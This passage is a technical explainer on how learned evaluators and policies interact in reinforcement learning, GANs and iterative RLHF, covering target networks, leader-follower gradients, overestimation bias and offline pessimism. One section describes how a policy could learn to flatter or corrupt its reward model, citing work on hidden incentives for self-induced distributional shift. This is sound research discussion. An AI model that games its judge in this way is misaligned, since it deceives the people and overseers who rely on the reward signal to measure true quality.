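Only the gain on Hopper is clearly large. Returns on Ant varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 1,000 in the main comparison. Even where the delay brought no gain, it halved the number of actor updates with little loss in performance.

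### When the policy learns from an old score

Averaging the evaluator's parameters over training steps reduces the noise from random training batches. If a copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the newest parameters at each step, and the noise is independent from step to step, the noise variance in the copy is only about 1/400 of the original. However, the copy then reflects parameters that are about 200 steps old on average.

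To see what this delay does, let the Dirac-GAN's generator learn from a copy $\bar\psi$ that catches up with the discriminator at rate $\kappa$:

$$\theta'=\tfrac12\bar\psi,\qquad \psi'=-\tau\left(\tfrac12\theta+\gamma\psi\right),\qquad \bar\psi'=\kappa(\psi-\bar\psi)$$

The eigenvalues now solve a cubic equation,

$$\lambda^3+(\tau\gamma+\kappa)\lambda^2+\tau\gamma\kappa\,\lambda+\tfrac14\tau\kappa=0$$

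All three have negative real parts exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the last one, which simplifies to

$$\gamma(\tau\gamma+\kappa)>\tfrac14$$

With equal speeds and $\gamma=0.25$, a copy slower than $\kappa=0.75$ destabilizes training. At $\kappa=0.25$, for example, the distance from the solution roughly doubles on every lap, whereas it would shrink to about a fifth if the generator learned from the newest discriminator. The old copy keeps pushing the generator in the same direction after the discriminator has changed its slope, so the generator overshoots further. Without a penalty, any averaging makes training spiral outwards.

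A faster discriminator allows a slower copy. At $\gamma=0.25$, the smallest $\kappa$ that keeps the game stable falls from 0.75 at $\tau=1$ to 0.5 at $\tau=2$, and from $\tau=4$ onwards the game is stable for every positive $\kappa$. A stronger penalty has the same effect. At equal speeds ($\tau=1$), the game is stable for every positive $\kappa$ when $\gamma$ is at least 0.5.

The acceptable lag also depends on how fast the generator moves. In discrete training, $\kappa$ is the fraction by which the copy moves at each step, divided by the generator's step size. If the copy moves 0.5% per step and the generator's step size is 0.01, then $\kappa=0.5$, which is too slow at $\gamma=0.25$ and $\tau=1$. If the step size is 0.001, then $\kappa=5$ and the same copy is safe.

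### Old samples, old anchors and old generators

Replaying past outputs also adds delay. If the discriminator trains on a buffer in which older samples gradually fade, it responds to a running average of the generator's positions. The delay then enters the loop at a different place than it does with the averaged copy, but the cubic equation and stability condition are the same.

The one-pixel GAN shows how a replay buffer can mislead a discriminator. Real images are white 80% of the time. If half the buffer comes from a generator that produced white 60% of the time and the other half from one that always produced white, the buffer is also 80% white. The best discriminator scores both colors at one half, so the current generator gets no gradient, even if it now produces only white. This may help explain why Pfau and Vinyals could not get a GAN with a replay buffer to produce correct samples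 in the long run.

Old data causes fewer problems for a critic. The reward for a past action is still correct after the policy changes, so the critic can use replay to learn about more actions than the actor currently takes. Pfau and Vinyals compare replay to fictitious play, in which a player responds to the average of an opponent's past strategies, and point out that only the evaluator can use replay. The actor cannot reuse the critic's old gradients, because they were computed for different actions.

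An old average can also stabilize training if a network is penalized for moving far from it, as in historical averaging. In the unpenalized Dirac-GAN, adding $-c(\psi-\bar\psi)$ to the discriminator's update makes training converge for every positive $c$ and $\kappa$, even though training would diverge if the generator learned from $\bar\psi$ directly. The added term damps the discriminator's rapid swings, while the generator still responds to the discriminator's current slope.

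Averaging the generator's parameters only for the final output, as many GANs do, leaves training unchanged.

| What is old | Purpose | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Critic copy that computes training targets (target network) | Keeps the critic's targets steady | Slows the spread of value estimates |
| Evaluator copy that scores the policy | Filters noise out of the score | Adds delay and can cause divergence |
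| Past outputs in the evaluator's training data | Keep the evaluator accurate on more outputs | Delay a discriminator's response |
| Average that anchors the evaluator's parameters | Resists rapid swings | Damps oscillation |
| Averaged generator used for the final output | Smooths the finished model | None |

### What target networks are for

Because a critic bootstraps, each update to it would, without a target network, also change the value it is trained to match. In TD3, each target-network update moves the target networks 0.5% of the way towards the current networks, so closing half of a gap takes about 138 of these updates.

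Fujimoto and colleagues tested what happens without this lag on the Hopper robot. With a fixed policy, removing the target networks made the critic's estimates more volatile, but they still converged to similar values. When the policy was also learning from the critic, the estimates diverged if the target networks were missing or updated too quickly. In this test, bootstrapping therefore caused the failure only when combined with an actor that kept moving towards the critic's errors, which then entered the next targets.

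The lag makes learning slower. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, so the true value is 100. If the critic matches its targets perfectly and starts from zero, a target network that copies the critic completely at each update reaches 63 after about 100 updates. A target network that moves only 0.5% of the way toward the critic at each update takes about 20,000. Designers accept slower learning because a steady target can prevent a much worse failure, and target networks are still in use. *HypEMBER* (2026), which trains controllers for families of physical systems, uses TD3 with both its target networks and its delayed actor updates.

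### Can the critic be the slow one?

Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022), in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, made the actor learn faster than the critic, reversing the usual order, and still proved convergence. A fast critic imitates policy iteration, which evaluates the current policy and then improves it. A fast actor instead settles on the best action according to the current value estimates before those estimates change much, and the critic then takes a small step towards the value of that action. This imitates value iteration, which improves the estimates directly without fully evaluating any one policy.

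Their proof covers problems small enough to store a separate value for each state. In experiments with up to 10,000 states, the reversed algorithm was about as accurate as the standard one and needed a similar amount of computation. *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (2024) extended the approach to critics that approximate the values. It derives a better bound on the number of samples the reversed order needs, and reports about half the training time on two of three test environments.

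These results do not justify a slow evaluator in general. The actor in Bhatnagar and colleagues' method compares actions using the cost each one incurs plus the critic's estimate for the next state, so errors in the critic cannot distort the immediate cost. A DDPG actor has only the critic's estimate to learn from, and a generator has only the discriminator's score.

In the one-step example with the critic $w\theta$, an actor that is much faster than the critic keeps switching between the two worst actions available. When $w$ is positive, the actor moves all the way to $\theta=1$. The critic overestimates the reward there, so it slowly lowers $w$. As soon as $w$ becomes negative, the actor jumps to $\theta=-1$, where the critic also overestimates the reward and raises $w$ again. With a fast critic, the actor goes directly to the best action.

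## What changes when the policy anticipates the evaluator's response?

A fast evaluator stays close to its best response, but the policy's gradient still treats the evaluator as fixed. The policy could instead account for how the evaluator will respond to an update. In game theory, the two would then be playing a Stackelberg game, with the policy as the leader and the evaluator as the follower.

Suppose the leader chooses $\theta$ to minimize $F(\theta,\phi)$ and the follower chooses $\phi$ to minimize $f(\theta,\phi)$. If $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the follower's best response, the leader's loss becomes $F(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$. Its gradient is the total derivative:

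$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}+\left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial F}{\partial\phi},\qquad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\phi^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second multiplies the follower's shift by the effect of that shift on the leader's loss. The formula for the shift comes from the follower's gradient, which is zero at the best response and must stay zero as $\theta$ changes.

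In the penalized Dirac-GAN, near the solution, the two players compete over

$$V=-\tfrac12\theta\psi-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$$

The generator adjusts its position $\theta$ to lower $V$, and the discriminator adjusts its slope $\psi$ to raise it. The ordinary gradient for $\theta$ is $-\tfrac12\psi$. The discriminator's best response is $\psi=-\theta/(2\gamma)$, and accounting for how this response changes with $\theta$ adds $\theta/(4\gamma)+\tfrac12\psi$ to the gradient. The $\psi$ terms cancel and leave $\theta/(4\gamma)$, so the generator moves straight towards the data at 0, whatever the discriminator's current slope. At $\gamma=0.5$ it approaches at a rate of 0.5, as it would with an extremely fast discriminator. Without a penalty ($\gamma=0$), the discriminator has no best response, and the formula divides by a curvature of zero.

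Once the discriminator has reached its best response, a small change in $\psi$ no longer affects $V$, so the second term vanishes. This happens in every zero-sum game. A minimax generator therefore benefits from anticipation only until the discriminator reaches its best response. In a general-sum game, the second term can remain large even after the follower has reached its best response.

### Unrolled GANs

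For each generator update, Metz and colleagues approximated the discriminator's response by simulating $K$ discriminator updates and differentiated the generator's loss through all of them. The real discriminator then took one ordinary step.

Running $K$ extra discriminator steps before each generator step also improves the discriminator, but it leaves out the second term of the total derivative. Metz and colleagues updated the generator against the unrolled discriminator without differentiating through the simulated steps, using the circle of eight clusters. The full method worked better, so the benefit did not come only from a more up-to-date discriminator.

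The second term discourages mode collapse. The generator minimizes its loss against a fixed discriminator by putting every sample at the highest-scoring point, so each ordinary update is a small step towards collapse. The simulated discriminator lowers the score of that point as samples gather there, which raises the generator's loss. With 10 simulated steps, the generator quickly spread over all eight clusters.

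A harder test used images that each combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. The table shows how many of them appeared in 25,600 samples.

| Size of discriminator relative to generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Metz and colleagues had to use small networks for this test because reasonably sized ones covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. Unrolling helped most when the discriminator was weakest, and they suggest that it effectively increases the discriminator's capacity. But on digits with random colors, a single unrolling step made the range of generated colors less accurate at every network size, perhaps by introducing new oscillations. The computation needed for each training step grows in proportion to $K$.

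*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) used the total derivative itself and extended the analysis to general-sum games. It proved that in a zero-sum game the leader's dynamics have no stable resting points except Stackelberg equilibria, a guarantee that simultaneous gradient play lacks. The proofs still require the leader to learn more slowly than the follower. In the paper's GAN experiments, the leader's update removed the cycling seen in simultaneous play and often reached a good solution at the same learning rates.

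### Actors that lead their critics

In the one-step example from Zheng and colleagues, the reward is $-\theta^2/5$ and the critic estimates it as $w\theta$. The critic's best response is $w = -\theta/5$. An ordinary actor treats $w$ as fixed, so even with the critic at its best response, the actor's gradient is only $-\theta/5$, half the true one. If the actor leads, its gradient also includes the effect of $\theta$ on $w$. The critic's response has slope $-1/5$, and raising $w$ by one unit raises the estimate by $\theta$, so this term adds another $-\theta/5$. The total is $-2\theta/5$, the gradient of the true reward.

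The two agree because a fully retrained critic always gives the correct reward for the actor's current action, so the actor, as leader, is in effect maximizing the true reward. The game is general-sum, and a faster-learning critic does not restore the missing half of the gradient.

The correction is less reliable when the critic is far from its best response. For any $w$, the formula gives the leader's gradient as $-w-3\theta/5$. At $\theta=w=0.5$, the ordinary gradient is 0.5 and moves the actor away from the best action, 0, while the leader's gradient is −0.8 and moves it closer. But at $\theta=0.5$ and $w=-0.5$, the ordinary gradient moves the actor toward 0, while the leader's gradient is 0.2 and moves it away. Even so, Zheng and colleagues found that the leader's update eliminated the cycling in this example.

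They then tested leader versions of three algorithms on simulated control tasks:

- **A basic actor-critic method** improved most when the critic also took several steps per actor step. On CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, the leader version with one critic step beat the ordinary version with 80.
- **DDPG** improved clearly on all four tasks when the actor led. When the critic led, it improved overall but not on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot.
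- **Soft actor-critic (SAC)** gained least. With the actor as leader, it was as good as the ordinary version or better.

The actor was the better leader in every comparison. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the curvature of the two losses. The critic's squared error usually has a well-defined minimum, so the actor can predict the critic's response. In the one-step example, the actor's objective $w\theta$ is a straight line in $\theta$, so a critic that led would have to divide by a second derivative of zero. Zheng and colleagues attribute SAC's small gain to its entropy bonus, which already makes ordinary training more direct.

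The comparisons are learning curves without a table of final scores, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size. The correction was also weaker on the continuous tasks. Zheng and colleagues added a constant to the critic's curvature to avoid dividing by very small values, setting it to 500 on these tasks and 0 on CartPole. The constant of 500 left little of the correction in any direction where the critic's own curvature was far below 500. The leader's update took about 15 times as much computation as an ordinary gradient, but total training time only doubled because most of that time went to simulating the robots.

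### What an ordinary actor update leaves out

*Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* identifies the missing term for any critic. It starts from the critic's residual, the amount by which the critic's estimates violate the Bellman equation:

$$\delta(s,a)=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]-Q(s,a)$$

A policy's true expected return equals the critic's estimate at the start plus the expected discounted sum of the residuals. Changing the policy changes how often it visits each state and action, and so how much each residual contributes to that sum. The usual actor update omits this effect. The missing term is a policy gradient with the residual in place of the reward. It pushes the policy toward states and actions where the residual is positive, meaning the critic's estimate is lower than the reward plus its discounted estimate one step later, and away from those where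 the residual is negative.

Suppose there is one state and two actions with true rewards 1 and 0, but the critic estimates them as 0 and 1. The ordinary update then favors the worse action. Adding the residuals, +1 and −1, to the critic's estimates gives the correct values.

The leader's gradient makes exactly this correction, and so equals the true policy gradient, if the critic stores a separate value for every state and action. The proof also assumes that the critic learns from the current policy's distribution of states and actions, and that the policy gives every action a nonzero probability. The result holds even before the critic has converged. Neural-network critics violate the first condition because their estimates share parameters.

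The experiments were less favorable to the leader's gradient than those of Zheng and colleagues. On a small grid world with four rooms, it reached a lower final return than a method that trains a second critic to predict future residuals. The paper attributes this to inaccurate estimates, because a batch of recorded steps does not show how a different policy would have changed the batch. On three continuous control tasks, adding the leader's gradient to SAC did not clearly help, while the second critic sped up learning on all three.

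Both studies found that SAC gained little from anticipating the critic. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the entropy bonus, while *Characterizing the Gap* points to the neural-network critic. Neither set of experiments separates the two explanations.

### Policies whose reward model learns from them

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers often retrain the reward model on the latest policy's answers, which makes the reward model a follower. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) worked out the total derivative for this case in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They call its second term the steering term because it measures how the policy's answers steer the reward model's future parameters.

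They showed that a leading policy would be doing ordinary reinforcement learning with a different reward for each prompt $x$ and answer $y$:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)+\bar g^{\top}\mathcal I(x,y),\qquad \mathcal I(x,y)=-H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\ell(x,y)$$

Here $\ell$ is the reward model's loss on the answer, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of its total loss. The influence function $\mathcal I$ estimates how the fitted parameters would move if one training example had slightly more weight. The vector $\bar g$ gives the effect of each parameter on the policy's average score. The product of $\mathcal I$ and $\bar g$ estimates how much the average score would rise after retraining if the policy wrote this answer more often. This estimate is a bonus on each answer, so a score-function update can use it.

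Ordinary iterative training drops the bonus, so retraining corrects an overrated answer only after the policy has moved towards it. By then, the policy may have found other overrated answers in regions where the reward model has little data. A small reward model may also be unable to correct one region without creating errors in another. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting decline in true quality "alignment collapse".

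They produced it in a simulation where an action is a list of 50 numbers. Only the first three affect the true utility, which peaks when each of them is 2. The reward model is linear, so it cannot represent a peak. The ordinary policy put more and more weight on the 47 irrelevant numbers, and its true utility fell. In a second simulation with a small neural-network reward model, the ordinary policy approached the best action and then drifted away.

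Some simpler remedies also helped in that second simulation. Widening the reward model's two layers from 32 to 256 units each largely removed the collapse. Enlarging its buffer of past outputs from 1 to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping the full history brought the policy close to the best action. Wolf and colleagues likewise got their best results by keeping the labels from every round.

### The correction and its results

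Computing the exact steering term for a large reward model is impractical. Gauthier and colleagues' method, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), therefore replaces $H$ with the identity matrix and uses the reward model's current parameters. It also considers only the effect of an answer on that answer's own score, not on the policy's average. For a squared-error loss, the correction becomes

$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\|^2$$

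where $U$ is the true utility. It penalizes overrated answers and rewards underrated ones, most strongly where retraining on the answer would change its score the most.

This "relaxed" version requires $U$ to be known. A "lookahead" version estimates the error from the reward model's two latest checkpoints. If an answer's score fell between the two, the method treats the answer as overrated.

The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and only the final layer of the reward model was retrained. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt and learned to imitate the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. A second, frozen copy of Llama acted as the preference oracle that supplied the labels for retraining. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA,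 a test of common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Unlike ordinary training, the relaxed version uses the oracle to choose among the eight answers as well as to label the chosen one. Its result shows that extra information about true preferences helps, but it is weak evidence that anticipation itself helps. The oracle is also an odd substitute for human preferences, because it scores an answer by the probability the frozen Llama assigns to it, and the policy started from the same model. Part of the gain may therefore come from keeping the policy close to its starting point.

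The lookahead version is the fairer test, and its advantage is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. All the training runs used the same random seed, so the p-value does not account for variation between runs. Still, the estimated errors had the same sign as the oracle's about 93% of the time, which suggests that consecutive checkpoints contain useful information.

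The comparisons may also favor caution over helpfulness, because the judge was instructed to punish confident false statements. In one published example, the ordinary policy correctly answered that no common vaccine permanently modifies DNA, while the relaxed version declined to provide information. All three policies scored nearly the same on general knowledge tests.

### Could a policy learn to corrupt its judge?

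The steering term rewards an answer for raising the policy's future scores, and one way to raise them is to corrupt the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues describe a leading policy as naturally self-correcting, but they note that answers get a bonus for pushing the reward model to overestimate them. They suggest that flattery could be an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model.

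Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this kind of incentive more generally. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. For instance, a news recommender can improve its accuracy by predicting its readers better or by making them more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause this shift hidden if the algorithm learns as though the incentive did not exist. An ordinary policy update hides the incentive to influence the judge because it treats the judge as fixed, while the total derivative reveals it by including the judge's response to the policy.

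In the simplest experiment by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the intended answer is 0 for both. However, a prediction above 0.5 for one number makes the other exactly 0 on the next step, which reduces the future error. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this. They often did when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. The loss was the same, but selection now favored learners that had made their own future task easier. In a simulated news service, adding population-based training made readers' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

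These results suggest that a policy could come to influence its judge even if nobody adds a steering term. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring training runs after several rounds of retraining may be selecting for policies that influence the judge.

Steering the reward model can correct its errors or manipulate it, depending on how retraining changes the average score. Suppose the reward model minimizes its squared error on the policy's current answers and can freely add a constant to all its scores. After retraining, its average error is zero, because otherwise a different constant would fit better. The policy's average score therefore equals the average label. If the labels are correct, a leading policy, which anticipates this retraining, maximizes true quality even when the reward model is too crude to score individual answers well.

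If the labels are wrong, the leader optimizes for the labelers' mistakes. Suppose an honest answer is worth 0.6 and a flattering one 0.3, and the judge currently scores both correctly, but people would label the flattering answer 0.9. An ordinary policy prefers the honest answer until the judge has learned the mistake. The leader shifts to flattery earlier because it anticipates that giving flattering answers will raise the judge's score for them.

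Even with correct labels, a reward model that cannot adjust its average can misestimate a policy's average score. Suppose it can only multiply an answer's length by a learned number. Short answers have length 1 and are worth −1.2, while long ones have length 3 and are worth −1. A policy that writes only long answers gets an average score of −1, which is correct. If a third of its answers are long, the best-fitting reward model gives an average score of −0.82, although the true average is −1.13. A policy that anticipates the reward model's response therefore prefers the mixture, because the reward model overestimates its average. A policy that treats the reward model as fixed would do even worse here, since the learned number is always negative and favors short answers. Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons don't guarantee a correct average either, since they learn only relative scores.

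FPO avoids this second kind of manipulation by ignoring an answer's effect on the scores of other answers, which makes it safer than the exact total derivative. With correct labels, the relaxed correction can only penalize overrated answers and reward underrated ones. But it would still push the policy to exploit labeling mistakes, and the experiments do not test this danger with human labelers, whom a policy might persuade or flatter.

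Krueger and colleagues proposed a defense called context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of the environment so that none benefits from the changes it causes. For learned judges, this could mean retraining each policy's judge on other policies' answers. Context swapping worked in their simple tests but not in the news simulation, where learners with the same incentive may still push their environments in the same direction.

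### Making the evaluator the leader

The order of play can also be reversed so that the reward model moves first. Its loss would then include the policy's response, so it could lower an answer's score before the policy exploited it. The policy would still treat the reward model as fixed, so its gradient would contain no term for its influence on the reward model.

Critics performed poorly as leaders in Zheng and colleagues' experiments because the actor's response was hard to predict. This difficulty may matter less for language models, whose training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty has strength $\beta$ and the policy can represent any distribution, its best response multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. When the reward model leads, this formula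 gives the policy's response directly.

In their review of related methods, Gauthier and colleagues credit Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) with an early method that uses this order and differentiates through the policy's response. Shen and colleagues (2024) and Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead add a penalty when the policy is not at its best response. Among other recent methods, Pásztor and colleagues (2026) set up the game between two policies, and Prakash and colleagues (2025) use a more stable approximation of the inverse curvature matrix.

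Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that the leader-follower formulation assumes one best response has been selected. A large reward model may have many, since different parameters can fit the same comparisons equally well but give new answers different scores. The leader's gradient then depends on which best response training reaches. Gauthier and colleagues' proofs assume a single best response, but in their small neural-network simulation, the reward model's loss violated the curvature condition behind that assumption at all 81 checkpoints they examined. Their simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the version with the full curvature matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

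## Why does a policy find its critic's errors, and does pessimism help?

A policy can benefit from its evaluator's mistakes by picking the option with the highest score, without anticipating or influencing those mistakes. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option is overrated on average even if every estimate is unbiased.

To see why, let each option $i$ have a true value $\mu_i$ and an estimate $V_i$. Call the option with the highest estimate $w$ and the truly best option $b$. Then $V_w\ge V_b$ and $\mu_w\le\mu_b$, so

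$$V_w-\mu_w\;\ge\;V_b-\mu_b$$

The right-hand side averages zero because noise doesn't affect which option is truly best. The winner's overestimate, on the left-hand side, therefore averages at least zero.

The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good and shrinks as their true values move apart, a pattern that still held after Smith and Winkler corrected their simulation results in 2007. If the options are equally good and the estimates have independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner's overestimate is the largest of $n$ noise draws. It averages 0.85σ for three options (Smith and Winkler's own example), 1.54σ for ten and 2.51σ for a hundred.

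Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy moves each estimate towards a prior expectation, and moves noisier estimates further. If the true values have mean 0 and variance 1, an estimate of 2 with noise variance 3 becomes $2/(1+3)=0.5$, while an estimate of 1 with noise variance 1/3 becomes 0.75, so the more reliable option now ranks higher.

A deterministic actor follows the critic's gradient in small steps instead of choosing from a list of actions, but the same bias appears. Let the true gradient with respect to the action be $g$ and the critic's gradient be $g+n$, where $n$ is an error that averages zero. A small step of size $\eta$ along the critic's gradient raises the critic's score by $\eta\|g+n\|^2$ and the true value by $\eta\,g\cdot(g+n)$. The difference averages $\eta\,\mathbb{E}\|n\|^2$, which is positive and grows with each action dimension that has a noisy gradient. Fujimoto and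 colleagues proved a more general version, assuming that the critic does not already underestimate the value of the policy that a true gradient step would produce.

### How bootstrapping compounds the error

Bootstrapping carries the overestimate of the chosen action into the critic's next targets, where it can build up. Suppose every state offers ten equally good actions and the critic's estimates have fresh noise of size σ. If the critic's average bias is $b$, the value of the chosen next action is too high by $b+1.54\sigma$, so the bias settles where

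$$b=\gamma\,(b+1.54\sigma)$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ this gives $b\approx152\sigma$. This is a worst case because real actions differ in value, but it shows that small errors at each step can add up to a very large one.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this problem in Q-learning, where the target contains the highest estimated value among the next actions. They showed that with $n$ actions and noise spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, each update can overestimate by up to $\gamma\varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$. A constant bias would not change the policy, but this one can hide the small differences in value that lead an agent towards a distant goal. In their analysis, a task with five actions, a path of 60 steps and a reward of 1 at the goal requires $\varepsilon$ below about 0.0094.

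They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal around an obstacle. With one type of neural network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could be above 1. Even their best-performing method failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above.

### Two critics

van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, separated the choice of an action from its evaluation. One estimate picks the action and an independent one scores it. The second estimate has no reason to be high for an action that won because of the first estimate's noise, so its score is unbiased for that action. It can still be lower than the value of the best action, because the first estimate sometimes picks the wrong one.

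Fujimoto and colleagues found that this did not fully solve the problem for actor-critic methods. Their two critics learned from the same replay buffer and from each other's estimates, so they shared some errors. TD3 therefore trains both critics on a target that uses the lower of their two scores. It trains its actor to maximize only the first critic's score, whereas SAC trains its actor to maximize the lower of the two.

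The table gives the average overestimate of the chosen action, in units of σ, for ten equally good actions.

| How the action is chosen and scored | Independent errors | Errors with correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One critic chooses and scores | 1.54 | 1.5 |
| One critic chooses, the other scores | 0 | 1.2 |
| The highest minimum of two critics wins | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| One critic chooses, the minimum scores (TD3) | −0.05 | 1.1 |

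Taking the minimum helps much more when the critics make different mistakes than when they make the same ones. If their errors were independent, TD3's rule would turn the accumulated bias of 152σ into an underestimate of about 5σ.

Fujimoto and colleagues measured the bias by comparing the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average return from 1,000 episodes. DDPG clearly overestimated on both robots they measured, Hopper and Walker2d, and taking the minimum of two critics greatly reduced the bias. They then recorded TD3's average return with the minimum removed or replaced by the double estimator.

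| Simulated robot | TD3 | Without the minimum | With double Q-learning instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 1,774 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 | 3,100 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 2,446 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 9,434 |

Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates helped far more than TD3's delayed actor updates, except on HalfCheetah, where neither helped. The minimum helps both by lowering estimates overall and by steering the policy towards actions the critics agree on. It is on average 0.56σ below the mean of two independent estimates, so it lowers the values of uncertain actions the most.

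### Pessimism when no new data arrive

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy that favors an overrated action eventually gets a lower return than the critic predicted, and the critic can learn from the result. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of recorded steps, so the critic gets no such correction when the policy moves to actions the data do not cover.

Suppose the data contain 100 trials of an action worth 1 and one trial each of 100 other actions worth 0, with reward noise of standard deviation 1. The good action's average reward will be close to 1, but the highest reward among the worthless actions will be 2.51 on average. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore almost always pick a worthless one. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this kind of error a spurious correlation, because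 the choice of action and the error in its estimate depend on the same data.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty $\Gamma(a)$ that is at least as large as the estimate's error. In the example, a penalty of 3 divided by the square root of the number of trials lowers the good action's estimate to about 0.7 and the highest estimate among the worthless actions to about −0.5. The policy then picks a worthless action only about 1% of the time.

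The general argument is short. If $\hat\mu(a)$ is the estimate and its error never exceeds $\Gamma(a)$, then the penalized score $L(a)=\hat\mu(a)-\Gamma(a)$ lies between $\mu(a)-2\Gamma(a)$ and $\mu(a)$. Let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest penalized score and $a^*$ the best action. Then

$$\mu(\hat a)\;\ge\;L(\hat a)\;\ge\;L(a^*)\;\ge\;\mu(a^*)-2\Gamma(a^*)$$

The loss from choosing $\hat a$ is therefore at most $2\Gamma(a^*)$. This bound depends only on how well the data cover the best action, no matter how many bad actions are poorly covered. Jin, Yang and Wang proved the same for sequences of actions, where the bound adds up the penalties along the optimal policy's path. They also proved that no method can do much better when rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

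The guarantee holds only if the penalty exceeds the error everywhere. Statisticians can calculate such a penalty for averages and linear models, but nobody has a reliable formula for a large neural network.

### Conservative Q-learning has a GAN's loss

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid estimating the uncertainty. Their method, CQL, adds a penalty to the critic's ordinary loss. If $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_D$ is the distribution of actions in the data, the critic minimizes

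$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

averaged over the recorded states, where $y$ is the usual target. The penalty lowers the value of the policy's actions and raises the value of the recorded ones.

A Wasserstein GAN's discriminator minimizes $\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[D(x)]$. CQL's penalty has the same form, with the policy's actions in place of generated samples and the recorded actions in place of real data. Both losses need a constraint to keep the scores from growing without limit. The Wasserstein GAN restricts the discriminator's slope, and CQL makes the critic fit the observed rewards.

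If the critic can store a separate value for every action, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

Suppose 90% of the recorded actions in some state are A and 10% are B. If the policy always chooses B, the critic lowers B's value by $9\alpha$ and raises A's by $\alpha$. If the policy matches the recorded proportions, the penalty changes neither value. Like a discriminator, the critic gives lower scores to whatever the policy produces more often than the data does. But the target $y$ remains in the formula, so a recorded action with a high reward can still be worth choosing more often.

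The reduction, averaged over the policy's own actions, is $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much $\pi$ differs from $\pi_D$. The method therefore has a GAN-like loss but penalizes this divergence instead of the Wasserstein distance, because a squared error restricts the critic rather than a limit on its slope. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value does not exceed its true value, though the critic may still overrate individual recorded actions.

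They checked the bound by subtracting each policy's true value from its estimated value. The table shows the difference on three sets of recordings from the Hopper robot.

| Recordings | Minimum of 2 critics | Minimum of 20 critics | CQL without raising recorded actions | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert policies | 3.7 million | 24,050 | −151 | −43 |
| Mixed | 15 million | 2,470 | −23 | −11 |
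| Medium policy | 26 trillion | 885,000 | −157 | −7 |

The lowest score from an ensemble of 20 critics was still far too high. If the critics' errors had been independent, their minimum would almost never have been an overestimate. But all the critics learn from the same recordings, so they can err in the same direction on actions missing from those recordings, and bootstrapping then multiplies the shared error. Agreement among an ensemble's critics is therefore poor evidence that their scores for such actions are accurate.

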